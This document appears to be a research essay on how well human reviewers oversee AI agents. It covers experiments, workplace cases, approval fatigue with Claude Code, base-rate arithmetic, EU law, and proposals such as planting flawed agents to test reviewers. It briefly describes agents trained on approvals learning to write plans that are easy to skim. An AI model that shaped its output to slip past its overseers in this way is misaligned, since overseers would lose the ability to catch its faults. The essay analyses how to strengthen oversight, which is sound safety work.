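Cohen and colleagues found that the AI's answer made people more accurate but didn't raise their confidence. The explanation made them more confident without making them more accurate, and there was no sign that its effect depended on whether the AI was right.

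In the second experiment, 100 people solved similar puzzles with different kinds of help. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. People who read explanations written by a language model agreed with 84.2 per cent of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 16.2 per cent of its wrong ones. People who saw the probability that the AI gave to each possible answer agreed with 75.8 per cent of correct answers and recovered from 37.5 per cent of wrong ones. With 20 people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant.

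These figures still show why the two rates need separate reporting. They give similar overall accuracy at the experiment's rate of AI errors, 57 per cent with explanations and 60.5 per cent with probabilities. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been 77 per cent with explanations and 72 per cent with probabilities. A company with a fairly reliable AI could therefore choose explanations for their higher overall accuracy, even though they would leave its staff worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

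Explanations worked much better in the third experiment. Eighty people answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| Help with logic questions | Agreement with correct answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
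| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here, explanations from a language model helped people accept more of the correct answers and recover from more of the wrong ones. Only the group given these explanations did better than the AI alone. The gain in accuracy is well supported, but the gain in recovery is less certain because the paper reports the same test result for both, which suggests that one is a copying error. Even this group left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

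Recovery is also a stricter standard than a feature check requires. A person who rejected the AI's answer but chose another wrong one didn't count as recovering, whereas an operator only has to keep the robot from running and doesn't need to know how to fix it.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

One defence of explanations is that they help when they make checking for a mistake easier than solving the problem from scratch. The results of Cohen and colleagues fit this idea. A reader can compare a written argument about a logic question with the question line by line, and may notice a faulty step. With a visual puzzle, the reader of an explanation still has to compare shapes and work out the pattern. However, the experiments did not measure how much effort checking took. The experts' explanations should also have been easy to compare with the questions, but they helped less than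 the language model's.

If the idea is right, the value of a feature list depends on which features are on it. An operator can object to door colour without knowing anything about robotics. "Height of the kerb" is much harder to object to, because the operator would have to work out whether the robot uses it sensibly. The scrambled income ranking was probably more like the kerb example. Almost anything on a census form has some connection with income, so people could find a reason for whichever feature came first.

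The apartment experiments can be read the same way. A buyer can easily check that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom, but only the alert, not the visible weights, drew attention to this problem. Making people decide for themselves first, or teaching them about an AI's limitations, may also prompt them to check.

### Why stated trust is a poor measure

Many studies nevertheless judge explanations by how much people say they trust the system. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace this emphasis to a research programme that DARPA, the American military research agency, launched in 2016 with user trust as a central goal. They would prefer experts to test AI systems against real outcomes rather than have the systems produce explanations to win users' trust.

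People's stated confidence can change without any change in what they do. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were 0.25 points out of 5 more confident in its predictions than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights, but they followed the model no more closely. The second experiment did not reproduce the difference in confidence. The data scientists with scrambled charts had less confidence in the model but were just as willing to use it, so a questionnaire about confidence alone would have wrongly suggested that the odd ranking had made them more cautious.

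Trust can also fall for reasons unrelated to a fault. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) examined software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Full explanations reduced people's trust in a trustworthy system compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complex. Shorter explanations of why the agent had chosen one action over another produced more trust than the full ones. An operator might therefore give an agent a lower trust rating because the list of features was tedious to read, rather than because a feature looked suspicious.

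Average trust ratings can also mislead when most agents are sound. Suppose a company has 100 robots, two of them flawed, and tries two designs for the feature list. The first raises operators' trust in every robot by one point on a seven-point scale. The second lowers trust in the two flawed robots by three points and leaves trust in the others unchanged. Average trust rises by one point with the first design and falls by 0.06 with the second, so the first would look better in a survey, although only the second gives operators a reason to stop the flawed robots.

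## What happens when such checks are used at work

Reviewers at work may have a queue of agents to release and a supervisor who wants to know why one is late, whereas participants in an experiment lose nothing by rejecting an agent. None of the workplace studies described here observed a complete feature check. Their reviewers judged individual people, payments or commands, and only one group, fraud analysts, saw a list of influential features. The studies do show how often people reject a computer's output when doing so is part of their job, and what discourages them from rejecting it.

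### Job centres in Poland

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes a program the Polish government introduced in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories, called profiles. A person's profile determined the help they could apply for. The program scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and length of unemployment, came from the job centre's records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes. They had no right of appeal, so the counsellor was their main protection against a wrong result.

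Counsellors could change the profile, and 49.3 per cent of them did so at least once. But they changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles.

Counsellors could accept the program's result without explanation, but to change it they had to write a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

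A low rate of changes doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a program that was nearly always right would need few corrections. But staff don't seem to have thought the program was that accurate. According to AlgorithmWatch, 44 per cent of job centres told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Some may have objected to the three categories themselves rather than to individual results, but counsellors probably let through many profiles they doubted.

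The figure of 0.58 per cent also leaves out some of the counsellors' influence. They chose which answer to tick, so they could affect the result without changing it afterwards. For example, homelessness was not among the 22 set reasons for having trouble finding work, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people whom employers turned away because they had no address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile regardless of the score. An operator under pressure to release a delivery robot could similarly keep asking for new lists based on different practice rounds until door colour dropped out of the top five, and the records would then show a check that found no problem.

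In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the program used, and the government agreed to abolish the program by December 2019. Its end had little to do with counsellors catching its mistakes.

### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, rejected a computer's advice much more often. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that shows a risk score from 1 to 20. If the program scores the risk that a child will be removed from home at 18 or higher, it labels the case "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

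A software fault sometimes made the program use wrong values, often zeros, so it displayed a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did.

Staff overrode the mandatory label in 34 per cent of cases by not investigating them. When the label was a mistake, they overrode it 43 per cent of the time.

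Staff did even better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. More than half of the underrated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range, which supports their choices. When an investigation should have been mandatory, staff were about equally likely to carry one out however low the displayed score was.

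They took some account of the program. After the launch, they investigated 71 per cent of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58 per cent before it.

This is evidence that people at work do not always approve what a computer proposes. Trained staff making serious decisions overrode many wrong scores, even when it took extra effort. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed past decisions, so they could not test why, but they suggest several likely reasons. Staff heard the call themselves and could open the family's records, which were correct even when the score was not. Those who had worked there before 2016 had also learned to decide without a score.

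An operator doing a feature check has much less information than the child-welfare staff had. The staff could correct a case by judging the family, without knowing that anything was wrong with the software, whereas the operator has to judge the software itself and may have only the list of features to judge it by. Watching some of the robot's practice rounds would give the operator an independent view, a little like the one the staff got from hearing the call.

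The program in Allegheny County did not show the features behind its score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing them might have helped staff discover the fault. Someone who saw "previous referrals: 0" for a family with a long history would have had good reason to report it. But they also think staff might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records, which would have left them worse at catching scores that were too low.

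### Fraud analysts with a list of six features

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested feature lists on three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed past purchases from a large online retailer. A model had given each purchase a fraud score too high for automatic approval and too low for automatic refusal. The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

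In the last stage of the trial, the analysts also saw a list of six features, coloured red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it. Three versions of the list showed the features that standard attribution methods rated as having the most influence on the score. For comparison, a fourth showed random features and a fifth showed features with no bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases with each version.

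| What analysts saw | Possible revenue lost through wrong decisions | Average time | Fraud identified | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With list from TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With list from TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With list from LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 38.7% | 2.6% |
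| With random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 29.9% | 1.6% |

None of the real lists led to better decisions than the score alone. With the lists, the analysts identified less of the fraud, though not significantly less, and two of the three lists made them significantly slower. The lists also made them more confident. The analysts were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone and 36 per cent with the list from LIME.

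The irrelevant list is the closest equivalent to finding door colour among a robot's main features. The analysts noticed something was wrong, since they rated the information much lower and were less confident than with the real lists, but they did not escalate more purchases. The data scientists shown a scrambled ranking of income features had reacted similarly.

The fraud analysts had a better excuse, because they could sensibly ignore a useless list and read the details of each purchase instead. Their three options also did not include rejecting the model. An operator in a feature check can reject it, and the trial can't show whether the analysts would have done so if allowed.

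The trial also had only three participants, who saw the displays in a fixed order, with the random and irrelevant lists last. They may have learned to ignore the lists by then, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest.

In an earlier trial with the same analysts, feature lists appeared to improve accuracy. Half of the purchases in that trial were fraudulent, the analysts could not escalate, and every mistake counted equally. The later trial kept the real fraud rate of 15 per cent and weighted mistakes by their cost to the retailer. Several things changed at once, and any of them could explain the different result, but it is still a reason to be cautious about experiments in which half of the agents are flawed.

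### Approving an agent's actions

Companies that use language-model agents depend heavily on human review. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in use or on trial. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74 per cent relied on people to check outputs and 52 per cent used a language model as a judge, often alongside people. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68 per cent said the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. At one company, the agent only recommends repairs to computer systems, and engineers carry them out.

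These reviewers check outputs and actions, so a feature check would add to their work. They may also have little chance to learn from their mistakes. Pan and colleagues found that teams running insurance agents discovered errors only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

The survey shows how common human review is but not how well it works. There are more detailed figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quoted an earlier figure of 93 per cent for the share of requests that users approved, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a figure of 97 per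 cent.

Anthropic acknowledges that most of those commands were probably safe, so approving 97 per cent may have been right. A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. The software vendor Hyrax reports that, in Anthropic's results, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6 per cent), while an automatic filter stopped 937 (89 per cent). The share that testers stopped fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

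Fatigue could explain that decline, but not why the testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Perhaps they didn't read the commands, or read them and couldn't see the danger. Anthropic had an interest in showing how poor human review can be, because it was arguing for replacing manual approval with the filter.

Hyrax reports that the same users reject plans much more often, 39 per cent of the time, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. This is encouraging for a feature check, which also comes before the work starts and covers the whole job. But people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want a different approach, neither of which requires finding a fault. A plan to rewrite a login page is also easier to judge than a statement that an agent relies on "input 17".

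### How oversight changes with experience

People give the agent more freedom as they get used to it. New users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. Among people who have used it for 750 sessions or more, the figure is over 40 per cent, according to the website jc-aiwiki's summary of the same study. However, the rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Experienced users may therefore be replacing routine approval with watching and stepping in, though the figures don't measure whether they interrupt at the right moments.

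Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more pessimistic. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who leave the work to an agent lose the skills they need to check it. They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. For example, an operator who no longer plans delivery routes may forget which features matter for a route.

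One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engines return results for a person to evaluate, whereas agents ask a person to authorise actions, which requires following a long plan as it unfolds. They present no approval figures of their own, and the rise in interruptions gives the objection some support. But experience with interrupting doesn't help with a feature check, because the check is over before the agent starts.

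They also warn that training agents on users' approvals may make the problem worse. A tired user approves plans that are short and confidently worded, so the agent learns to write plans that are easy to skim. A company could make the same mistake with feature lists by choosing the layout in which operators approve them fastest.

### Time, blame and authority

Lack of time is the simplest cause of rubber-stamping. A Polish counsellor who stopped to think about one person's profile kept the next person waiting. Agents produce long records faster than people can read them, so their reviewers are short of time too.

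Operators are often blamed more for holding back a sound robot than for releasing a flawed one. When they hold one back, customers complain that morning and everyone knows who made the decision. A fault in a released robot may take months to appear, and the operator then shares the blame with the engineers who trained and tested it.

This can lead a perfectly rational operator to approve robots that the company would want held back. Suppose that releasing a flawed agent costs R times as much as delaying a sound one. Holding an agent back is then worthwhile if the probability that it is flawed exceeds

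1 / (1 + R)

If a flawed robot costs the company 100 times as much as a delay, the company should want the robot held back whenever the chance of a flaw is above about 1 per cent. But an operator who expects only five times as much blame for a flawed robot as for a delay is better off approving it whenever that chance is below about 17 per cent. Polish counsellors had an even stronger reason to approve, because they had to justify only their changes.

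Allegheny County's requirement that a supervisor approve overrides also made them harder, yet staff there often made them. This may be because a supervisor who approves an override shares the blame for it, whereas someone who has to justify one in writing bears the blame alone.

Reviewers also need authority. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as the work of someone with the competence and authority to change an output. Polish counsellors formally had this authority, but according to AlgorithmWatch, the computer's result was final in many areas, while in others it was only one part of a broader assessment. The software and rules were the same everywhere, so the difference came from local habits.

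A later study of the Polish program, *How Context Matters*, makes the related criticism that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human thinking. It finds that policy, organisation, professional standards and technology also shape what staff do. This matters for the experiments on feature lists, because nearly all of them vary what people see but leave out supervisors, queues and blame for mistakes.

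Mitchell and colleagues point out that users of AI agents have a further conflict of interest, because the person who approves an agent's actions is often the person who wants the task finished. An operator responsible for the day's deliveries likewise has a reason to find the robot's feature list acceptable.

### When one agent in 200 is flawed

Even a reviewer with enough time and authority has a problem if flaws are rare. Suppose that one agent in 200 is flawed, and that the reviewer detects 90 per cent of flawed agents with a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. This is better than any of the rates estimated earlier from experiments with pairs of agents. Out of 2,000 agents, the results would be:

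| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 9 | 199 | 208 |
| Released | 1 | 1,791 | 1,792 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1,990** | **2,000** |

Only 9 of the 208 alarms are real, or about 4 per cent. In general, if p is the share of agents that are flawed, D the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

pD / [pD + (1 − p)f]

The false alarm rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.45 per cent for half of the alarms to be real.

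The check is still useful because it reduces the share of flawed agents among those released from one in 200 to about one in 1,800. It also raises about 22 false alarms for each flawed agent it catches, so it is worthwhile if releasing a flawed agent does more than 22 times as much harm as delaying a sound one. That is probably true for a robot that might injure someone.

An operator who reviews one agent a week gets a flawed one about once every four years, and nearly every agent the operator holds back turns out to be fine. Only 4 per cent of alarms are correct, which falls between the two thresholds in the earlier example, so the company would want the robot held back but the operator would be better off releasing it.

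A manager who rewarded accuracy would make this worse by favouring reviewers who rubber-stamp. The careful reviewer is right about 1,800 of the 2,000 agents, or 90 per cent, while someone who approves every agent without looking is right 99.5 per cent of the time.

When flaws are rare, reviewers may also catch a smaller share of them. According to signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should reject an agent only if it is more likely to be flawed than sound, given its list and how common flaws are. If half of all agents are flawed, the reviewer in the example does best by catching 90 per cent of the flawed agents and wrongly rejecting 10 per cent of the sound ones. If one in 200 is flawed, the same reviewer does best with a much stricter criterion for rejection, which catches only about 22 per cent of flawed agents and almost never rejects a sound one.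 The reviewer's sensitivity, or ability to tell flawed agents from sound ones, is the same in both cases (a d′ of about 2.6).

People don't calculate their criterion like this, but there are signs that they become less watchful when nothing goes wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, for example, vigilance seemed to fade after a single correct task. The decline among the Claude Code testers also fits this pattern, though they may have been tired. In the fraud trial, Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that how analysts judge purchases depends on how much fraud they expect.

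### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the people in charge must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, override or disregard those outputs, and intervene. They must also stay alert to automation bias. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

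Knowing about automation bias protects people only modestly. When Adebayo and colleagues warned people about spurious signals, those who saw concept scores became more suspicious of both sound and flawed classifiers. Mitchell and colleagues also object that rules of this kind barely address whether a person can realistically meet them at each decision.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, provides for human intervention as a safeguard against fully automated decisions about people. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) says that the operator should have the necessary expertise. But Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, warns that requiring oversight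 may reduce scrutiny of an algorithm without making it safer if people can't do what the policy expects of them.

A regulator can't judge how good a feature check is by counting rejections. If one agent in 200 were flawed, a perfect reviewer would reject 0.5 per cent of agents, slightly less than the share of profiles that Polish counsellors changed. To tell that reviewer from one who rejects a few agents at random, the regulator would need to know which agents were flawed, for instance because someone had planted the faults.

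## Changes to the check that have been tested

Airports already plant faults to test the security officers who screen baggage. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, and the system records whether they caught the planted item. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report an average hit rate of 88 per cent at one European airport. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

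The planted items also make threats less rare and give screeners regular feedback. People find a smaller share of targets when 2 per cent of bags contain one than when half do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. But a hit rate of 88 per cent shows only that an airport can measure screeners while they work, not that planting items makes them better.

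The planted items also have to look real, because screeners who learn to spot bad editing could score well and still miss a real bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with planted items, and 34 per cent either looked badly edited or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These faults affected 65 per cent of images of loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of images of bags.

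### Planting flawed agents

The same idea is untested for feature checks, but a company could try it in two ways. It could train a robot that relies on door colour and put that robot in the queue for approval. It could also add "colour of the front door" to a sound robot's list, which takes much less work but tests only whether the operator reads the list.

Using both would show where the check fails. Let r be the share of doctored lists that operators reject, D the share of planted flawed robots they reject, and f their false alarm rate. If operators react to a doctored entry as they would to a real one, the share of flawed robots whose flaw shows in the list is

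p = (D − f) / (r − f)

Suppose operators reject 80 per cent of doctored lists, 52 per cent of flawed robots and 10 per cent of sound ones. Then p, the share of flaws that appear on the list, is (0.52 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent never appear there, so the company needs to improve the list more than the operators.

Planted robots would expose rubber-stamping quickly. An operator who reviews 50 robots a year, five of them planted, might normally catch 70 per cent of flawed ones. That operator would have about a one in 400 chance of missing all five planted robots, so anyone who misses them all has probably stopped looking. But five tests are far too few to tell a 70 per cent detection rate from a 50 per cent one. With 20 operators and 100 planted robots between them, the company could estimate the average rate to within about nine percentage points. It would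 also have to count false alarms.

### Measuring whether the list helps

A related measure tests the explanation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, define error verifiability as how well a language model's justification helps a reader judge whether its answer is right. They sort answers into four groups and measure how often readers judge correctly in each group when they see the justification:

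| | Judged correctly without the justification | Judged wrongly without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | The justification should not spoil this | The justification should reassure |
| **Answer is wrong** | The justification should not hide the error | The justification should reveal the error |

The score is the plain average of the four results. A reader who accepts everything scores 50 per cent, no matter how rarely the model is wrong. A company could use the same score for feature lists by replacing right and wrong answers with sound and flawed agents.

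A higher score doesn't prove that the list helped, though. People are inconsistent, so they would correct some of their mistakes just by judging the same agents again. The company would need a comparison group that judged the agents twice without a list.

Zhu and colleagues gave competition-level mathematics problems to 19 students, who judged 83.6 per cent of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9 per cent with them. The difference is well within chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped. The researchers then tried to improve the justifications and tested them with language models as readers. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler wording had mixed effects, and simpler wording lowered the score by up to eight points on school arithmetic. Making uncertain justifications sound less confident usually raised the score by less than two points.

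Adding information worked better. For mathematics, a model compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out disagreements, which raised the score by two to eight points. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, which raised the score by three to nine points. If this carries over to feature lists, a tidier layout would help less than a new fact, such as "repainting the door changed where the robot stopped in 30 of 100 trials".

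### Briefing reviewers about limitations

Telling people about an AI's weaknesses takes even less work. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in Britain, after publicly registering their hypotheses and planned analysis. Participants looked at 15 pictures of skin lesions, each shown with a program's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had influenced the program. They then rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was.

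Five groups received different introductions. The first saw no example predictions, the second saw confident ones, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly turning, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot.

This briefing had little effect. After adjusting for differences such as people's prior trust in AI, the researchers found no difference between the groups on a general trust questionnaire. People told about the limitations rated individual predictions differently from people shown no examples, but only on some measures. Their ratings did not get closer to the program's actual performance as they saw more cases.

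Each person in the study saw one of five sets of cases. The sets explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in people's trust ratings and the introductions added 5.4 per cent, so neither affected trust much. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases mattered more than the introduction. The sets explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how far people's trust was from the program's real performance, and the introductions added about 3 per cent. But the program was more accurate on some sets than on others, so the same ratings would have been closer to the truth on some sets.

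Nobody in this study had to accept or reject anything, so it can't show whether a briefing helps people catch faults. A warning about a specific kind of fault may have more effect than a general one, although Adebayo and colleagues' warning also lowered some ratings of the classifier without a fault.

### Making people think before they see the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes a person stop and think at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. For a quarter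 of the meals, the AI overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice before they saw it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | With a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
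| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With the forcing functions, people were more than three times as likely to choose correctly when the AI was wrong. They still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have used the AI's correct suggestions slightly less. The averages imply that they chose correctly on about 67 per cent of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72 per cent when they saw the suggestion immediately. At these rates, a forcing function raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. Few companies will have that many flawed agents, so most would have to justify the extra step by the harm a flawed agent can do.

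Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. This is mainly a correlation between trusting or liking the system more and doing worse when the AI was wrong. Average ratings did not differ significantly for trust (3.72 out of 5 with a forcing function and 3.91 without) or for willingness to use the system often (3.62 and 3.78), although people found the system significantly more complex with a forcing function. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer one.

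The researchers also found that people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others on the full task of finding both the right ingredient to remove and its best replacement. Both groups gained about equally at choosing the ingredient to remove, which is closer to spotting a fault.

The operator could list the features a delivery robot should use before seeing the ones it does use. It would then be easier to notice an unexpected feature, such as door colour, or a missing one, such as pedestrians. Committing to a list might also make it harder for the operator to invent a reason for door colour afterwards. This is untested, though giving their own estimates first did seem to help people in the apartment experiments.

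### Making the check cheaper than the task

People may also skip a check because it takes too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when checking them is much easier than doing the task alone.

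Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits from a maze was correct. In most of the studies, a simulated AI named the right exit 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are hard to solve unaided, but did not clearly reduce it in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help at any size, because people had to trace them through the maze themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

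The researchers also tried a route that turned blue once it had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But software that can colour the route blue has already detected the error, so it could reject the answer without a person. A feature list that printed "door colour" in red would also raise the question of whether a person is needed.

These results are good evidence that the effort of checking matters, which the experiments by Cohen and colleagues only suggested. However, a feature list is a less conclusive explanation than a route, because an odd feature may be harmless, while a route through a wall is certainly wrong. A company might do better to make odd features easy to investigate, for example with a button beside each feature that runs the kind of what-if test CREST suggests.

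### A structured review

The US Army developed the after-action review, a group discussion of what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what happened and why. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) adapted it for people assessing an AI agent. Their 65 participants had experience with strategy games but had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a game in which two sides send troops along two lanes to destroy each other's bases.

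The agent chose its moves by predicting what would follow from each one, and participants could see some of these predictions. The predictions contained ten known faults. In one, a damaged base regained health, which the rules don't allow.

The game paused at two points. Each time, the 33 people who used the procedure wrote down what the agent had just done, why they thought it had done so and what they would change. They then searched the predictions one row at a time and answered the same questions about every problem they found. The other 32 people wrote down only what the agent had done and could search in any order.

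| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision: faults found as a share of reports | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The procedure roughly tripled the share of faults found. Precision rose too, so people were not just reporting everything. The paper describes them as almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. They still missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and most of their reports either matched none of the ten faults or repeated one they had already reported.

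People who used the procedure spent significantly more time searching but did not report a significantly higher workload. The extra time may explain part of the gain, and its effect can't be separated from that of the questions or the fixed order. All participants knew that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems, and the researchers had exaggerated some of the faults to make them easier to see. The experiment included no sound agent, so it can't show whether the procedure would lead people to reject more agents that are fit for use.

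An operator could go through a feature list in a similar way, one feature at a time, writing down what the robot probably uses each one for. Approving the list would then take about as much effort as rejecting it, unlike in the Polish job centres, and a supervisor could see whether the operator had thought about door colour.

### Writing rules instead of reading a list

Reviewers can also state what must be true of an agent and let a program search for exceptions. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, in *Beyond Value*, built such a system, called CheckList for RL, for an agent that plays the same strategy game. They adapted the idea from a method for testing language programs. Reviewers can write three kinds of rule, shown here with possible equivalents for the delivery robot:

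| Kind of rule | Example from the game | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| A predicted situation must make sense | No troops without a building that produces them | No parcel both delivered and still on board |
| One situation must follow from another | A base never regains health | The battery never gains charge on the road |
| An irrelevant change must not matter | Swapping the two lanes only swaps the predictions | Repainting a door doesn't change where the robot stops |

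The agent's developers tried the system on a single game that the agent had lost, which contained 103,520 predicted steps between situations. In 26,540 of these, about a quarter, the agent predicted that the opponent's top base would regain health, which the game's rules don't allow. Little could be learned about this problem from the agent's win rate, because it won 80 to 90 per cent of its games against various opponents.

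Lam and colleagues then gave seven graduate students who had studied reinforcement learning a 30-minute tutorial and asked them to write as many rules as they could in the rest of a two-hour session. They wrote 126 rules, or about one every five minutes per person. Of these, 98 were sound, 12 described something that is usually true and worth investigating when it isn't, and 16 were wrong. About two-thirds of the usable rules were original rather than variations on examples the students had seen. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people find more faults with rules than by reading an explanation.

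A program can check rules in thousands of situations, while a person reviewing feature lists gets tired. A violation is also much harder to explain away than an odd feature. But an operator who never suspects door colour won't write a rule about it, so a feature list could be a good source of ideas for rules. The method also needs an agent whose predictions people can read, which rules out many neural networks.

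### Questioning what the agent has learned to want

In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein apply feature attributions to an agent's goals. Their agents learn from pairs of recordings in which one is better than the other. From these they derive a reward function, a formula that scores how desirable a situation is. Several formulas usually fit the same recordings. For example, a self-driving car may learn from recordings of drivers who stop for people walking dogs. If the recordings never show a dog alone, the car can't learn from them whether to stop for one.

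A human tester picks a situation from the recordings and asks the agent to explain its score. The agent shows how much each feature contributed. If "dog" has almost no weight, the tester can reject the explanation before the car ever meets a stray dog. The agent then offers an explanation based on another formula, the tester chooses the better of the two, and the agent updates its beliefs:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) × P(D | R) × P(R)

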